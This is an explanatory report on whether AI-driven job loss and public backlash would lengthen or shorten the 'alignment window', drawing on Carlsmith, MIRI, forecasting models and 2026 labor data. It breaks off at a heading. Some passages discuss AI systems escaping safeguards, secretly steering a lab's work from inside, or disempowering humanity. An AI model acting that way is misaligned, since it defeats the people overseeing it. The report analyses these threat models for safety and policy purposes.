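# Would economic disruption and public backlash from AI end or extend the alignment window?

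## What the alignment window is and how a social shock could change its length

The alignment window is a possible period in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) when AI systems are capable enough to do much of the research on making AI safe, but not yet capable enough to overpower the people and safeguards around them. Some AI companies are counting on such a period because human safety researchers are few and work slowly. Mass job losses, a financial crash, unrest or public anger at AI could shorten or lengthen the window, and could also change how useful it is.

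Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as the people who build and use them intend, even when nobody can check. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic who writes on the subject in his own name, considers it solved only when people can safely get the main benefits of superintelligent agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own and are far more capable than humans. The field is a long way from that. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who said in January 2026 that alignment was still "on easy mode" because the models weren't really superhuman yet.

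Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, including those that companies have built but not released. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that the big laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them. Compute is the chips, data centers and electricity that companies use to train, test and run models.

When AI research is automated, AI systems design, run and interpret the experiments that produce their successors. This creates a feedback loop in capability, since better AI does better research on AI. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) contrasts this capability loop with a safety loop, in which people use AI they can trust to improve safety, and the improvement lets them use more capable AI safely. The safety loop has to keep up with the capability loop, or somebody has to hold the capability loop back.

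### The two edges

Carlsmith defines the window in the same essay, where he calls it the "AI for AI safety sweet spot" and gives it two conditions. First, frontier systems must be capable enough to radically improve safety, if people can draw that ability out of them. Safety here covers building the next systems safely, measuring how risky they are, and holding back when the risk is too high. Second, any attempt by these systems to disempower humanity must have at most a trivial chance of success, given the countermeasures in place.

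The alignment window opens when AI becomes capable enough to be very useful for safety work and closes when it becomes capable enough to be catastrophically dangerous. When it closes depends on what AI systems could do, whatever their goals. During the window, an AI with bad goals might still do useful work if the security around it works and people can check its output. After the window closes, people depend on AI systems choosing not to take over.

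Carlsmith sketches a five-step plan for using the window:

1. Reach it, or create it by building better countermeasures.
2. Stay in it for as long as possible.
3. Get the AI systems to show the safety-relevant skills they have.
4. Do an enormous amount of safety work with them.
5. Hope that things are a lot better afterwards.

Staying in the alignment window takes restraint in building more capable models, and doing the alignment work takes investment. A recession or an angry electorate could plausibly affect both.

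The alignment window probably opens gradually, at different times for different kinds of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith expects AI to take over empirical research, where experiments can test ideas, before conceptual research, where the only test may be humans thinking hard about them. For some tasks, the window may already be open. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists among the recent achievements of frontier systems a proof about the breakdown of the equations of fluid flow and draft patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system. But proofs and patches are much easier to check than most alignment research.

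### From capability to months

Both edges are levels of capability, and neither is a date. The length of the window in calendar time is therefore a quotient:

length = (capability at the closing edge − capability at the opening edge) ÷ speed of progress

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as though they were extra chips, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for computing per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithmic efficiency, then round the result, 11.25, down to 10.

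The length of the window depends on how fast effective compute grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the window's two edges are a factor of ten apart in effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the window lasts a year. If automated research triples the pace, so that effective compute grows a thousandfold a year, it lasts four months. If hardware spending stops rising while chips and algorithms keep improving as before, growth falls to 4.5-fold a year and the window lasts about eighteen months. Nobody knows the real gap, or quite how effective compute converts into dangerous or useful abilities.

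The timing of a delay also matters a lot. A year's delay before the window opens moves the window to a later date but doesn't change its length, unless the slower pace persists once the window opens. This is why Carlsmith suggests that, if the world is capable of only a limited amount of restraint, it might do best to use it inside the window. The pace is also likely to be faster inside the window than before it, because AI that can help with alignment research can probably help with capability research too.

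The quotient is a simplification because countermeasures can move the edges of the gap and there is more than one developer. Better computer security, for instance, widens the gap by raising the capability level at which an AI could escape and do serious harm. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected in the comments that each developer has its own capabilities and safety limits, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. If so, the window closes for everybody when the least careful of the leading developers crosses the edge.

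A longer window wouldn't necessarily produce more safety. In Carlsmith's account, the result also depends on compute, money, staff and the attention of leaders. If a slump doubled the length of the window but cut the monthly safety effort by two thirds, a third less work would get done overall. The forum post *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* strongly objects to "superalignment", the plan of having AI align its more capable successors, on the grounds that most laboratories would spend such a period racing ahead on capabilities.

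### Where a shock can act

A social shock could delay the opening of the window by slowing AI progress, for example if investors lose confidence or residents block data centers. The extra time would help human researchers and legislators somewhat, but they would not yet have AI that could do most of the research.

A shock that changes the pace of AI progress during the window changes the window's length directly, but the ways to change that pace may be different once the window has opened. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company whose AI can do research could probably run about twenty times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking chips away from other work. A rule on how the company uses its existing chips might do a lot to limit this, while blocking its next data center would do little.

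Safety effort can change independently of the pace of capabilities progress, and outcomes depend partly on the ratio between the two. A company short of money could cut its safety teams first, or a frightened public could push it to give them more compute. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, argues that outcomes depend on how much developers can invest in capabilities and in safety, and on how well they can coordinate to keep the two in proportion. If AI automates capability research sooner than safety research, staying safe will take more effort.

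Finally, a shock can weaken or strengthen the state. Somebody has to notice that the window is about to close and make developers stop or prove their systems safe. Competing companies are unlikely to do this on their own, so it takes state capacity, which means money, staff, expertise, attention and enough legitimacy that people obey. Carlsmith notes that a fast and disruptive transition to advanced AI could degrade a society's general competence in many ways. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* doubts that governments could still halt AI even if they wanted to, and criticizes the debate about a pause for assuming they could.

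The same event can push the length of the alignment window and readiness for its end in opposite directions. An economic crash might lengthen the window by slowing AI progress, but also leave the government with no money or attention for AI, so that nobody is ready when the window closes.

### Two opposed theses

According to the first thesis, disruption ends the window before alignment work matures. A laboratory with chips, power and automated researchers can keep making progress for some time in a country that is falling apart, but stopping the laboratory takes a functioning government. Alignment research needs years of steady funding, and then someone has to make developers use the results. If millions of people lose their jobs quickly, politicians will be preoccupied with the emergency, and foreign rivals will seem more threatening. The argument for racing will then get stronger just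 as the systems get more dangerous.

In *Automation and its Discontents* (2025), the philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred describe several ways a social shock could shorten the alignment window, though they end up defending the opposite thesis. They warn that unemployment among educated people could increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI. It could also raise the risk of war and bring authoritarian movements to power, which would make international cooperation harder. These effects would lower the window's closing edge, because more people could help or imitate a dangerous system, and would make the state less able to guard that edge.

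The rival thesis starts from the same job losses. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that losing work to AI could create what warnings about extinction have not, a mass movement strong enough to win an enforceable international ban on frontier AI research. A company can explain away an accident as a glitch that it will fix, but mass unemployment is harder to explain away. Unions would have allies among small businesses and even employers' organizations that faced ruin. This coalition would demand a freeze on AI at a level where it threatens no more jobs, which would incidentally keep out the most dangerous systems. Sterri and Skjelbred also count temporary moratoria as bans, since these would give safety researchers more time.

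Political will can also change quickly once AI affects people's lives. Carlsmith observes that frontier AI relies on huge amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, so a government that wanted to slow it could intervene there. The public's complaints may be shifting toward the risk from misaligned AI. Axios reported that the backlash was mostly about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers until September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives.

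The argument that backlash will slow AI dates back to at least May 2023, when *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* made it without taking a position on whether a slowdown would be good. Genewein and colleagues now list societal backlash and deliberate slowdown among the frictions that could hold up progress, but also note that economic and military competition may override these frictions.

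The backlash thesis relies on rapid job displacement, which is also the main danger in the disruption thesis. Defenders of the backlash thesis partly concede this difficulty. Sterri and Skjelbred say displacement has to be rapid because gradual losses let governments buy off discontent and leave workers blaming themselves. Their argument requires enough automation to alarm workers but not so much that society slides into chaos or authoritarian rule, and it's unclear who could control the amount. They also admit that a labor-led ban might stall alignment research or stigmatize it. A backlash extends the useful period only if it holds back capabilities and lets safety work continue.

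### The view that there is no window

Some people think the period both theses describe will never exist, because AI will be either unhelpful or unsafe for alignment work until humans have made radical progress on alignment themselves. A stronger version of this view holds that ordinary humans can't make that progress and that people with enhanced intelligence would have to. Carlsmith understands the stronger version to be the view of the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI. A footnote to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* supports his reading, reporting that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's leading figures, believe humanity should pursue cognitive enhancement first and leave technical alignment until later. They argue in their book that any AI able to solve the hard part of alignment would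 already be too smart and too dangerous to trust. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* quotes this passage and disputes it.

The main counterargument is that systems about as smart as humans have few routes to catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt thinks they would struggle to build an independent power base or run a world-leading laboratory in secret, and that a company watching for this could catch them steering its work from inside. He thinks the danger peaks later, at mild to moderate superintelligence. This seems a decent reason to expect some gap between the window's edges, though it's a much weaker reason to expect a long one. He also suspects that AI will automate capability research before safety research, which would use up the gap quickly.

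If MIRI's leaders are right, each month of slowdown helps far less. Carlsmith expects that enhancing human brains would take more than a decade, because scientists must develop the methods, the enhanced people must come into being, and then they must do the research. Running copies of human brains on computers might be quicker, with a lot of help from AI. An extra year or two from a crash or a protest movement would therefore matter mainly as a step towards a longer slowdown. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) concludes that only a worldwide "off switch", probably followed by a long-term halt, avoids unacceptable risk. The two camps also disagree about what a slowdown should permit. MIRI's proposed treaty would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research, and a critic replying to the proposal's announcement objected that it would also slow ordinary safety research. Someone who doubts that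 such research can work would consider that a small loss.

### The order of the questions

Judging a shock's effect requires answering the questions in a certain order, because an early answer can make a later question irrelevant.

1. Is there a window at all? If not, only a shock that leads to a very long halt does much good.
2. Does mass displacement come before or after the automation of AI research? Anger that arrives after the closing edge can't extend anything.
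3. How does the shock reach the laboratories and the state? Lost investment, lost tax revenue and lost elections act on different parts of the problem.
4. What are people actually opposing? A campaign against a data center or a chatbot may leave frontier development untouched, and a demand for pacing (deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable models) would be aimed straight at it.
5. Has opposition of that kind stopped a technology before, and under what conditions?
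6. How much safety does each month of delay buy, given who is working on the problem and with how much compute?

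## Whether mass job loss would come before or after AI research is automated

Public anger about lost jobs can extend the alignment window only if it comes before the window closes, so it matters a lot whether AI puts large numbers of people out of work before or after it takes over most of the research at AI companies. Voters and governments would have years of warning if mass job loss came first. But if AI takes over the research first, it could become catastrophically dangerous while most people's working lives look much as they do now.

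Both changes are gradual, and people disagree about their order partly because they use different thresholds for each. "Automated research" could mean that AI writes most of a laboratory's code, or that the laboratory no longer needs human researchers. "Mass job loss" could mean a few terrible years for graduates and call-center staff, or permanent unemployment for a tenth of the population.

### The case that research goes first

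Holden Karnofsky, in *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*, argues that world-changing AI could arrive around the same time as AI-driven unemployment, or before it, though people often treat unemployment as the near-term problem and world-changing AI as a distant one.

His example is truck driving. If AI took it over, more than three million Americans would need new jobs, but they would probably find them, since centuries of automation haven't raised the long-run unemployment rate. To keep those people out of work for good, AI would have to beat them at nearly everything anyone might pay them to do, including caring for people, doing intricate manual work and interviewing their neighbors. Some of these jobs might pay well, because automation elsewhere would make society richer. An AI that made low-skilled workers unemployable would therefore need something like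 human-level language, logic, dexterity and social skill.

An AI system good enough to cause mass job loss is probably not far from one that can do everything scientists and engineers do. Karnofsky thinks there is a solid chance that the artificial scientist comes first, because it could do without the physical dexterity and interpersonal skills that some other jobs require.

This is a strong argument about permanent unemployment, but a backlash could happen without it. Karnofsky sets temporary job loss aside as part of the economy's normal churn. In 80,000 Hours' *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss, lower incomes*, the economist Michael Webb points out that people who lose their jobs in big plant closures tend to find others, but often at wages that stay about 25% lower. A few million office workers in that position could be furious even though they had jobs.

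AI research is also easier to automate than most office work in several ways. Its experiments are software, so it needs no robots. Many of its results are easy to check, such as whether a change makes a training run faster. It can also tolerate frequent failure, because one excellent idea makes up for a hundred bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them makes financial sense even while the AI is expensive to run, and few laws require a human to do their work. AI companies also understand the job unusually well and have detailed records of how their own staff do it, which they can use as training data.

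Most importantly, an AI company can automate its research without anyone outside the company adopting anything. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reports that Amodei predicted in early 2025 that AI would be writing up to 90% of code within six to nine months. By January 2026 this was largely true at Anthropic, but at most other businesses AI wrote about 20% to 40% of code. At Google, another frontier AI developer, AI's share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*.

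Code is only part of research. Thomas Kwa, who has worked on AI forecasts at the evaluation nonprofit METR, cites an Anthropic figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. That is not eight times as much research, because someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill researchers call taste.

There is less evidence on taste, but it supports the same conclusion. IFP, an American think tank, describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. The result is also some evidence that the alignment window is opening, but success on one problem with a measurable score is only weak evidence about the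 conceptual work that Carlsmith expects to be harder.

### The case that ordinary jobs go first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue the opposite in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (research and development), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. They begin with where AI's economic value would come from.

American labor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to research funded by private firms and about as much to public research, which together make up roughly a fifth of the growth. The rest comes from things like more and better equipment, better management and people learning on the job. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. A company whose AI could do either kind of work would earn far more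 by selling it as a general worker.

They also think research is harder to automate than it looks. A standard US occupational survey lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judged that an AI with only abstract reasoning could do six of them, including just one of the five most important. The other four required work such as handling dangerous materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They then had GPT-4.5, a language model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work needed either a body or skilled, independent use of a computer. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already have taken many jobs that are more routine.

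Erdil and Barnett's remaining argument is that a laboratory that replaced all its researchers with AI would still need chips to run experiments. If ideas and experiments are complements, meaning that each is of limited use without more of the other, then millions of AI researchers would soon be limited by compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is below one when inputs are complements. One estimate for labor and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Erdil and Barnett calculate that if AI research were similar, a feedback loop running on a fixed stock of chips would stop before it made software ten times more efficient. They admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research.

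They conclude that AI's effects will be "diffuse and salient", meaning spread across the economy and obvious to everyone. They expect waves of automation to displace workers on a large scale and public opinion to shift profoundly before AI causes explosive technological progress, which is the order the backlash thesis depends on.

### How well the case for jobs first holds up

The growth figures don't show whether mass job loss or automated AI research would come first. A laboratory could get nearly all its revenue from selling AI for office work and still automate its own research first, because better research keeps it ahead of its rivals. Governments have a similar incentive to put AI research, chip design, cyber operations and weapons development before office work, because automating them would add more to national power, even if it added less to national income.

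Medical scientists are also a poor stand-in for AI researchers, because AI research doesn't involve physical tasks like preparing tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett are right that AI research takes more than abstract reasoning, since an AI has to work independently for a long time without losing track of what it is doing. But AI has been improving quickly at this. IFP reports that the length of software tasks frontier models can complete, measured by how long a human would need, doubles about every seven months.

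Erdil and Barnett also point out that decades of better programming tools never caused an explosion of scientific progress, which is some evidence for bottlenecks. But tools that write most of a laboratory's code are very new, and companies have barely begun to reorganize around them.

The compute argument is stronger. AI could loosen the bottleneck by helping to design better chips and algorithms, but manufacturing the chips and building data centers would still take time. If compute limits progress, AI could take over nearly all research without speeding up progress very much. The window would then open before mass job loss and stay open longer, leaving more time for a backlash.

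### Why job loss lags behind capability

Automating a job takes much more than a machine that can do it. The automatic telephone exchange dates from 1892, according to Webb. But the number of human operators in the United States kept rising until 1920, by which time the telephone monopoly AT&T was the country's largest employer. The last manual operator's job disappeared around 1980. The economist Raghuram Rajan, in Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, gives a later date for the technology, saying that automatic exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but this still leaves a lag of about sixty years.

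Webb attributes the delay to the fixed cost of converting each exchange. Converting a city exchange saved the wages of many operators, but a rural exchange might have only one, and the new equipment was still expensive. AT&T therefore converted the big cities first and the most remote places last.

Electricity and computers also spread slowly. Economists usually date the arrival of electricity to 1894 and of computers to 1971, and each took about 30 years to reach half of its eventual adoption. Computers and software made up only about 2% of the American capital stock in 1990 and 8% in 2000.

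AI should spread faster than this because it runs on computers that firms already own. Rajan expects software to be one of the exceptions to slow adoption. But Webb found that upper-middle-income jobs are the most exposed to AI, with exposure peaking at about the 88th percentile of pay. Many of those jobs belong to doctors, lawyers and accountants, whose professions have powerful lobbies and a say in who may do their work. They could delay AI's adoption for years after it was good enough to do the work.

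Automation can also reduce jobs without many layoffs, or not reduce them at all. Cash machines cut the number of staff each bank branch needed, which made branches cheaper to open, and total employment in branches rose. Where jobs do disappear, an employer with high turnover can stop hiring instead of firing people. Young people then find fewer openings, but there may be no sudden mass layoff to protest against.

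An AI laboratory resembles a big-city telephone exchange. Its expensive workers are concentrated in one place, and the company that would install the automation also makes it. The delay in adoption that protects a rural accountant's job for ten years might protect an AI researcher's for only a few months.

### How weak links slow everything down

Economists have a more general reason to expect slow effects. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of complementary tasks. The tasks that improve most slowly are "weak links" that limit total output however good the others become. For example, a law firm whose AI drafts contracts in seconds can still close only as many deals as its lawyers can negotiate.

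In the model, firms switch a task from people to machines once machines become cheaper. The switch itself brings almost no gain, because the two cost the same at that point. The gain comes afterwards, as machines keep improving faster than people. Growth accelerates as more tasks switch over, but the remaining human tasks limit it.

Jones and Tonetti calibrated the model to the history of American automation and ran it forward. By 2040, output is only 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration, and by 2060 it is 19% higher. This barely depends on whether AI eventually automates everything or leaves some tasks to humans for good, as output per person looks much the same for the next 75 years either way. They describe the numbers as very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in the past. The bigger worry, to my mind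 an obvious one for any such exercise, is that AI may not spread like the combine harvester.​

If weak links are as important as Jones and Tonetti think, most people will remain useful at work for decades and mass unemployment is a long way off, though particular occupations could still suffer painful losses. Weak links would also slow research, because Jones and Tonetti treat the production of ideas as a set of complementary tasks too. Whether mass job loss or automated AI research comes first then depends on which kind of work has fewer weak links. A hospital has hundreds, many of them physical or legal, while an AI laboratory has research taste, compute and perhaps a few others, and AI is already improving at research taste.

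### Forecasts and signs in 2026

IFP cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that point to full automation of AI research by 2028. These companies have a commercial interest in sounding close to a breakthrough, but their employees are harder to dismiss as marketers. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, more than 1,350 of them signed a statement calling for tools to manage the speed of frontier development. IFP reads the statement as assuming that the companies are close to fully automating AI research.

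Kwa's forecast is later. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the median simulation has AI doing more than 99% of the tasks in AI research in 2032. The core of the model is a formula for research output:

research output = (human labor ÷ (1 − f))^α × compute^ζ

Here f is the share of tasks that AI does, and α and ζ measure how much extra labor and extra compute help. Kwa assumes that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. When AI does half the tasks, humans concentrate on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much labor. When AI does 99%, each remaining task gets a hundred times as much. But α is only about 0.1 to 0.35 in Kwa's ranges, so this hundredfold gain multiplies research output by only about 1.6 to 5. Growth in compute accounts for much of the remaining increase in output, which fits Erdil and Barnett's point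 about bottlenecks.

The model also implies a long period in which AI does most but not all of the research. If effective compute kept growing at the model's starting pace of about 13-fold a year, AI would take roughly three to seven and a half years to go from doing 50% of tasks to 99%. Faster progress along the way would shorten this. The alignment window could open well before the period ends, while job losses mount.

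Kwa built the model in about 15 hours from what he calls educated guesses, and he doesn't put much weight on the exact date. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Such forecasts can be very sensitive to their assumptions. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a more complicated model on which Kwa based his own, forecast the full automation of coding about three to five years later than an earlier version had. Kwa found that changing one of its parameters could move that date from 2028 to 2049.

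Kahn reports that in January 2026 Amodei expected AI as capable as all humans by early 2028, and the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs sometime between 2027 and 2031. Amodei explains the gap between the two by saying that AI will take a while to spread through society. In February, the research shop Citrini published a more extreme scenario, in which AI ends most white-collar employment by 2028. Rajan describes the panic this caused in financial markets, but considers the scenario too pessimistic because adoption is slow.

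It isn't clear whether AI is speeding up AI research yet. According to IFP, Anthropic's own tests put its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. AI was automating some components, but humans remained involved. Decrypt reported that about 88% of Google's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

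In an interview published a few weeks later, on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that he did not claim the process runs on its own.

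These accounts are compatible. AI could be doing a large share of the research work while progress stays on its usual trend. Research may also have sped up between October and late November, when Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. But frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster research, and the October report is better evidence than a remark in an interview. For now, AI has taken over a lot of the labor of AI research at Google without clearly making the research faster.

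### Which order is most likely

The least likely order seems to be several waves of mass job displacement before AI can do most AI research. AI labs have adopted AI in their own work much faster than other firms have, and the reasons are unlikely to go away. Full automation of research before the public notices any job losses also seems unlikely, because programmers and junior office staff are exposed to the same AI abilities that automate research.

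Mass job loss and the automation of AI research would probably overlap, with research somewhat ahead. AI would be doing most of the work at the laboratories while job losses were serious in a few occupations and only a worry in the rest. Those losses would give the public some warning, but it might not be enough to create the broad coalition that Sterri and Skjelbred describe.

Policy could also change the order. IFP proposes that pacing should move compute and talent away from the riskiest automated research, partly towards spreading existing AI. This would delay the automation of research and bring job losses forward, so mass job loss could come first even if research would otherwise have been automated first.

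The dates below are illustrations rather than forecasts. In each case the window would open somewhat before AI does nearly all of the research.

| Order | Illustrative dates | What the public would have seen before the window opened | Evidence that this is the real order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs first | Mass displacement in 2027–2030; AI does nearly all AI research from about 2033 | Layoffs in many industries; most people know someone who lost work to AI | Job losses spread far beyond software while capability stays on its old trend and laboratories still depend on human researchers |
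| Research first | AI does nearly all AI research by 2028; mass displacement after 2031 | Frequent new models and scientific results; fewer jobs for programmers, but little change in most workplaces | Independent tests show capability accelerating and laboratories need few people to steer research, while most firms still use AI for a minority of their work |
| Together | Both happen between 2028 and 2031 | Graduates struggling to find work, and the first large layoffs in offices | Job losses spread from software to other office work in the same year or two that laboratories stop needing most of their researchers |

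## How to tell how much work AI has displaced so far

AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States by December 2026, but it may have made it a lot harder for young people to get office jobs. To measure displacement properly, economists would need to know how many people employers would have hired and kept without AI, which nobody can observe. They rely instead on employers' explanations for layoffs, comparisons with workers in jobs that AI affects less, vacancies in earlier years, and what workers report.

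### The official figures

Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%*, 2026), the lowest rate since January 2025 (Berger, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, 2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

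Berger attributes the odd combination of steady unemployment and occasional monthly job losses to slow labor force growth rather than AI. The labor force grew by only about 337,000 over the past year, compared with more than a million the year before. With so few extra people wanting work, employers can keep unemployment steady by adding a few tens of thousands of jobs a month, and ordinary noise will sometimes push that number below zero. Slow growth could also hide displacement, because unemployment doesn't have to rise if AI removes jobs while fewer people are looking for them.

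Office work as a whole doesn't seem to be collapsing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over at 2.6% in October. Professional and business services had added 269,000 jobs in a year, but the information sector, which includes software publishers and media companies, lost about 33,000 between August and October.

These surveys are too imprecise to detect a slow change early. The payroll survey covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, but a monthly change in employment has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant. AI could remove 50,000 jobs a month, or 600,000 a year, without the loss being statistically detectable in any single monthly report. The unemployment rate also leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work, such as a graduate who goes back to university because they can't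 find a job.

### What employers say about layoffs

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Through October 2026, employers cited AI for 121,401 cuts, about a fifth of the total, according to Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. They cited only economic conditions more often. In November, they cited AI for 28% of 75,321 cuts, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). That brings the year's total attributed to AI to roughly 142,000, or fewer than one in a thousand members of the labor force.

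Job cuts that employers attributed to AI were 160% higher in the first eleven months of the year than in the same period a year earlier, according to a Chinese summary of the count, 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) records that announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41% over the same period. More than half of that fall came from government, so it is weak evidence about AI either way. The rise in cuts attributed to AI could mean that employers are replacing more people with AI, or that they are giving a new explanation for cuts they would have made anyway.

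Sceptics favor the second possibility. Kate Fortmueller, who researches film and television labor at Georgia State University, told Cameron that AI often seems to be "a convenient boogey-man" for chief executives who want to cut staff and please shareholders. Saying that a company is modernizing sounds better than saying it hired too many people or can't sell its products. Goldman Sachs also found AI's role in layoffs modest and unproven in late 2025, according to Lichtenberg's *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* (2025).

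The monthly figures give the sceptics some support. Employers cited AI for 1,265 job cuts in October and about 21,000 in November, but AI's ability to replace people clearly didn't increase sixteenfold in between. A few large announcements can dominate a month's total. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, many of them probably from Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. If the company carries out the plan, those jobs would disappear over several years.

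The count is still useful evidence. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, says that consumer products makers and insurers are now citing AI, which mostly technology companies did before, and that they tie it to long-term plans for how the work gets done. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record. An insurer's claim is more believable when it names the work being automated than when it mentions AI in passing.

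Employers' incentives could also reverse. If AI layoffs start to drive away customers or draw hostility from legislators, executives will describe them in other terms, and the count of AI layoffs could fall while displacement rises. The count also leaves out jobs that employers never fill.

### What payroll records show

The best evidence on unfilled jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026). They used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

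The study found no widespread displacement. Employment across its sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

The results are much worse for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

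The employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed jobs opened because employers hired fewer young workers into the most exposed jobs, not because they laid more of them off. After 2022, young workers in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, and the drop was at least as large as for young workers in the least exposed jobs. If a company hires twelve junior analysts a year instead of twenty because of AI, it displaces eight people who won't appear in a layoff count or know that AI was the reason.

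The two most exposed groups of occupations held about 57% of young workers' jobs in 2022. If employment in those groups had kept pace with the less exposed ones, a rough calculation suggests that young workers would have more jobs, by about 12% of their 2022 total. Young workers are less than a tenth of the sample, so the shortfall is at most about 1.2% of all the jobs in it. By comparison, all the cuts that employers have blamed on AI since 2023 come to about 0.13% of the American labor force. The 1.2% is probably too high as an estimate of lost work, because a young person who becomes a nurse instead of an analyst lowers employment in the more exposed occupations and raises it in the less exposed ones, which widens the gap even though that person still has a job.

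Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, but not in those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. They made the comparison using records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. This difference is the strongest sign in the study that AI is responsible, since higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce it.

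### How far to trust the payroll result

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say plainly that they have not shown that AI caused the gap, and there are three serious reasons for doubt.

The first is education. Exposed jobs tend to need degrees, and recent graduates may be struggling for another reason, such as poor schooling during the pandemic. Young workers' employment fell by about 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. But controlling for education may remove part of AI's own effect, if AI is especially good at the things people learn from textbooks.

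Exposed jobs were also on an unusual path before ChatGPT. They gained about 13 points on the least exposed jobs during the pandemic, by mid-2020, and then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that decline only reversed the gain. The other 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal, because the decline continued for more than three years after the gain was gone.

Perhaps the most worrying problem is that national data show a much smaller employment gap for young workers than ADP's data do. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the margin of error for the 2-point estimate includes zero. ADP's sample has too many large firms and AI-exposed occupations to represent the whole economy. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) traces the discrepancy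 mainly to education, health care and public administration, and attributes part of it to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

The gap is probably real among the large employers that ADP serves, and AI is probably one of its causes, but the 19% figure can't be assumed to hold for the whole country.

### Vacancies and surveys of workers

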